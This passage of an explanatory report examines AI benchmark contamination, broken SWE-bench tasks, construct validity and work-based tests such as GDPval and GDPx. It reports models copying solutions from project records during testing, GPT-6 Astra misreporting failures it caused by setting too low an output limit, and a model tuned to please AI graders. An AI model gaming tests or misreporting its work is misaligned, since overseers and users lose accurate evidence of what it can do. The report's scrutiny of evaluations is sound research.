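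*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a test in which models recalled file locations up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues used BenchChecker to remove tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data. This cut the top ten entries' success rates by more than a fifth on tasks that take one to four hours. The loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which the team attributes to newer models generalising better. But the remaining tasks are mostly ones whose fixes programmers later removed or rewrote, and those may be harder for other reasons.

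The faulty tests were found in an audit of 138 tasks. OpenAI chose these because its older model o3 failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they are not a random sample. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. If the faulty tasks are impossible to pass, the highest achievable score is about 84%, just above the best model's 80.9%.

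A model that scored above 84% would have to pass some of the faulty tasks. It could do so by remembering the original fix, by guessing the missing detail from conventions in the code, or because the auditors were too strict. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning mentioned that the Django web framework had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes, which an experienced Django programmer might also know. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, at least 449 of the 500 tasks are passable, and the ceiling is closer to 90%. Scores between 84% and 90% would then partly reward knowledge of details that the tasks left out.

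OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Automated checks with a final human judgment had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers had found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

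If no model could pass a broken task, the top score could not exceed about 70%. The leading model's 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, they considered the main fault to be lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading.

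Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because models were copying solutions during the test from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Filtering training data would not prevent this. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tests from scratch. In February, it suggested privately written tasks as a way to reduce exposure, citing those in GDPval, its test built from paid work.

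Artificial Analysis switched to the DeepSWE test, which may have problems too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two models' scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with their scores on versions of those tasks that have changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. One would expect such drops if developers had tuned their models to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

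### When exposure matters less

The strongest models' results on GSM1k suggest that exposure matters little once a model can solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over more careful filtering of the training data, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. But grade-school arithmetic was easy for the leading models in 2024. A model that would score 95% unaided can gain at most five points from memorised answers, whereas one that would score 20% on a hard test could gain far more. The GSM1k results therefore don't show how much exposure matters on tests as hard as Humanity's Last Exam.

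Models also forget test questions as they train on more text. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text that included benchmark questions. In a model with 774 million parameters, four copies of each question raised accuracy by about 15 points. A smaller model was trained on some questions 144 times, then on fresh text for five times the amount recommended by the Chinchilla rule, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Its advantage on those questions disappeared. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, gained 17 points from four exposures and lost 87% of that gain after 13% of its remaining training. Many current models train for well over five times the Chinchilla amount, so a few copies of a test early in a model's training may do little to inflate its score.

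How much a model forgets depends on when it sees the test questions and what training follows. The effect stopped fading when the model trained repeatedly on the same text, and it was strongest when the questions were spread evenly through training, as copies of a popular benchmark are likely to be. Models have little time to forget test items that they see late in training. The experiments also used only exact copies and did not cover the later stages in which developers turn a base model into an assistant. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that models forget, but questions seen 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training. ERNIE can recite most of GSM8K, which shows that a finished base model can retain a great deal.

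Contamination may inflate scores without changing the ranking if all models benefit equally. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Balepur and colleagues likewise found that removing the flagged items left their ten models in the same order.

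Those 47 models date from the era of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a correlation across such a wide range of ability reveals little about close rivals. Paraphrasing also fails to expose a model that trained on the paraphrases, although Xiao and Cheng got a similar result (0.972) with newly written items. Rankings are less stable when exposure is unequal. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answered questions about events, and their accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher when the outcome was known before their training cutoff. Their ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.532 with their ranking on 94 clean ones. Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves, since 46 of the 94 were collected later. A hospital can't learn from even an accurate ranking whether a model answers 70% or 90% of its questions correctly.

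## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, and do tests built from paid work do better?

A hard benchmark with unseen items can still measure something other than the ability in its name. Anyone who builds a test of "reasoning" or "safety" has to explain why success on its tasks is evidence of that ability. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to find out how many of their creators give such an explanation.

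### How creators justify their benchmarks

The team started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language technology conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out most of them, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each paper handled the steps from phenomenon to claim:

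| Step | What the 445 papers did |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | 78.2% defined it, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Task | Under 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Choice of items | 39.3% relied at least partly on whatever data were easily available; 17.1% drew at least some items at random |
| Metric | 81.3% used exact matching at least in part; 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
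| Claim | 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity |

The first row implies that only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition of what they measure. Alignment benchmarks often lack one, because they often measure things like "harmlessness", which people define in different ways.

Exact matching works well for arithmetic, but it can't grade a legal brief or a slide deck, so benchmark creators who rely on it have a reason to leave such work out. The lack of statistics is harder to excuse, because without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether one model's lead over another is real or just noise.

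Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the phenomenon they want to measure, separate it from other skills that the task demands, choose representative items and explain the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, analyse the models' errors and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. The error analysis is perhaps the most useful check on validity. Failures caused by bad reasoning support the validity of a reasoning test, but if models fail because they format their answers wrongly, the test needs changing.

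The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. More importantly, it examines how authors justify their benchmarks. A paper that gives no justification may still describe a good test, so the review does not show how many benchmark scores are misleading.

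### Sound tests and broad claims

Bean and colleagues also applied their recommendations to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and it did fairly well. Its creators had the problems written from scratch, gave the writers varied starting points and had people check the results. But they didn't keep any problems private, analyse errors or measure how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and how much from logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling every problem by how much it demands of each skill.

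Their call for greater clarity when people read GSM8K scores as evidence of logical reasoning seems too mild. A model could raise its score just by reading the questions better, so until someone separates reading from reasoning, a higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, shows the same problem with a harder test. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief, assess three increasingly broad claims that people base on it:

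1. The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this.
2. The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, because GPQA covers three sciences and has no open-ended questions.
3. The model has general reasoning abilities at graduate level. GPQA largely fails to support this. Better evidence would include results on logic puzzles or philosophical reasoning, and a correlation with real graduate exams.

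The questions themselves are sound, and a model that answers them all correctly has done something difficult. Developers and journalists go wrong when they infer the third claim from the first. This mistake can affect regulation as well as marketing. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk.

Desai and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They found that a good score on one reasoning benchmark predicts good scores on others. But knowledge benchmarks fit the same pattern, so "reasoning" may be the wrong name for what the tests share.

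### The case for trusting benchmarks anyway

Defenders of benchmarks can point to that overlap. If a model that does well on one test tends to do well on most others, the scores probably reflect some general ability, and a badly named benchmark can still identify the stronger model. Epoch AI's combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, relies on this, because a single number would be close to meaningless if the benchmarks ranked models in unrelated ways.

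Rankings can also be more reliable than scores. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that methods that improved results on ImageNet, the photograph benchmark, tended to improve models on other tasks too. Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt had tested a version of this in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a new dataset as large as ImageNet but with very different content, and trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. ImageNet had evidently been a good guide to which designs were better, even though its categories were chosen haphazardly.

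This is strong evidence about designs, because every design was trained on the same new data. Language models that take the same test, however, differ in their training, and some developers may have tuned their models to the test.

A general index is less useful for choosing between close rivals, which is the choice people mostly need help with. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* places GPT-6 Astra three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, although GPT-6 Astra led the index by two points.

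### Trying the models on real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which gives a rough check on the index. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders applied the same requirements they would set for a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score is the percentage of those requirements the work met, and 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, consistent with their similar positions on the index.

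A month later, the index was a poor guide to how two models performed on work tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks and Fable averaged 82%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

It is still a small test at one organisation. It has 11 equally weighted tasks, so a single task that one model completes perfectly and the other fails completely moves the gap between their scores by nine points. The tasks also reflect what a research group needs, and a law firm might see a different gap or none. The result is a good reason to doubt that two models tied on the index are equally useful, but it doesn't discredit the index as a broad measure of progress.

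The choice of metric matters here too, since Fable 5.2 scored 82% by one metric and zero by another because no model met the employee standard on any task. Hong and colleagues note that a model can earn points on the easier requirements and fail the one that matters. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A researcher would have to throw out that finding however well the rest was done. Epoch AI also dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the average score doesn't measure the share of Epoch AI's work that models can do.

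### Why OpenAI built a test from paid work

Hong and colleagues offer three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Low ecological validity makes the problem worse, because even a genuine improvement on exam questions may not carry over to office work.

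An economic evaluation uses tasks that people are paid to do. If a buyer wants sales forecasts and the test item is a sales forecast, the score needs much less interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl made this exception for work samples.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is the best-known test built from paid work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. To choose the occupations, OpenAI combined wage and employment data with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each job. An occupation counted as knowledge work if at least 60% of its listed tasks involved no physical work.

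GDPval's tasks include writing legal briefs and making slide decks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how experts compare a model's output with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's as better, as good or worse. This lets GDPval include long documents that exact matching couldn't grade, and there is no answer key that could contain errors.

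OpenAI's paper *GDPval* (2025) gives the lag in economic statistics as a main reason for testing models directly on realistic work. Firms take years to adopt a technology, partly because procedures and regulations have to change, so the statistics trail what models can do. A direct test could give an earlier signal.

### The same criticisms applied to GDPval

GDPval's scores rose quickly. Transformer reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models had climbed from roughly 10% before launch, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that the figure for GPT-5.2 was 70.9% by December 2025. That figure includes ties, so graders judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's in about seven in ten comparisons.

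OpenAI then reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it instead showed results on a second, internal version of the test. OpenAI therefore replaced the first version as a headline test within 14 months, and using real work evidently didn't make the test last much longer than an exam.

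One way to delay saturation is to compare models with each other instead of with a fixed human standard. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this in GDPval-AA, which gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The second version uses a rotating panel of three AI judges and gives a model up to 250 turns per task, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. But Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

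Contamination is a smaller worry for GDPval than for GSM8K, but still a real one. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, an average of five per occupation, along with an automated grading service. The tasks have no single correct answer to memorise, but a developer could train a model on the public ones or keep adjusting it until its work scored higher with the grader. OpenAI could check for this by comparing scores on the public tasks with scores on the other 1,100. An internal second version is better protected, but outsiders can't inspect its tasks for faults like those auditors found in the SWE-bench tests.

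GDPval's construct validity depends on what its scores are used to claim. They are decent evidence that a model can produce a good document from a complete brief, but much weaker evidence that it can do the job, because each task is a single, fully specified request. An accountant also has to find out what the client needs, track down missing records, notice that a figure looks wrong and revise the work after a complaint. The GDPval paper describes plans for more interactivity and context in later versions. In its experiments, models did better when the task gave them more context, which suggests that they would do worse in an office where nobody has written everything down. Under the 60% rule, up to two fifths of an occupation's tasks may also be physical work that the test leaves out.

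Appearance may also affect the ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) points out that models did worse on plain-text tasks, where layout can't help them. More than 80% of the deliverables are in other formats, such as PDF and Excel, so attractive formatting could raise the overall win rate even when the content is no better. This evidence is indirect, since plain-text tasks may differ in other ways. Having graders compare the same content with and without the formatting would show whether formatting affects the ratings.

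The research firm SemiAnalysis, which runs a rival benchmark called GDPx, raises a different objection. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing domains by their share of GDP is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven across the economy. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 areas where the firm expects the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. The two approaches test different claims, since GDP share is a sensible guide to the economy as a whole but a poor guide to where an expensive new model will pay for itself. GDPx was also far from saturated at its launch in November 2026, when the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

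### Do work-based tests agree with each other?

Two tests of AI on paid work gave very different results in autumn 2025, which suggests that the ability to do such work is not a single phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.1 was nearly level with professionals on GDPval, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole projects from freelance platforms, completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Scale AI, a data company that helped to build the index, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as truncated videos and missing files. The two tests used different kinds of work and different standards, so both results can be right, but they give very different impressions of how close AI was to replacing office workers.

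The newest models also rank differently on different tests, with GPT-6.2 Astra substantially ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPx but behind it on Epoch AI's own tasks. Part of the reason is GDPx's alignment category, which partly tests whether a model asks permission before acting and protects personal data. Astra scored 37.6% in that category and Fable 9.3%. If the 11 areas count equally, this alone gives Astra an advantage of about 2.6 points, which is large on a test where the best overall score was 12% at the start of the month. Kan and colleagues rate Astra as bad at software engineering, so a company choosing a model to write code would be unwise to pick Astra because of its overall lead.
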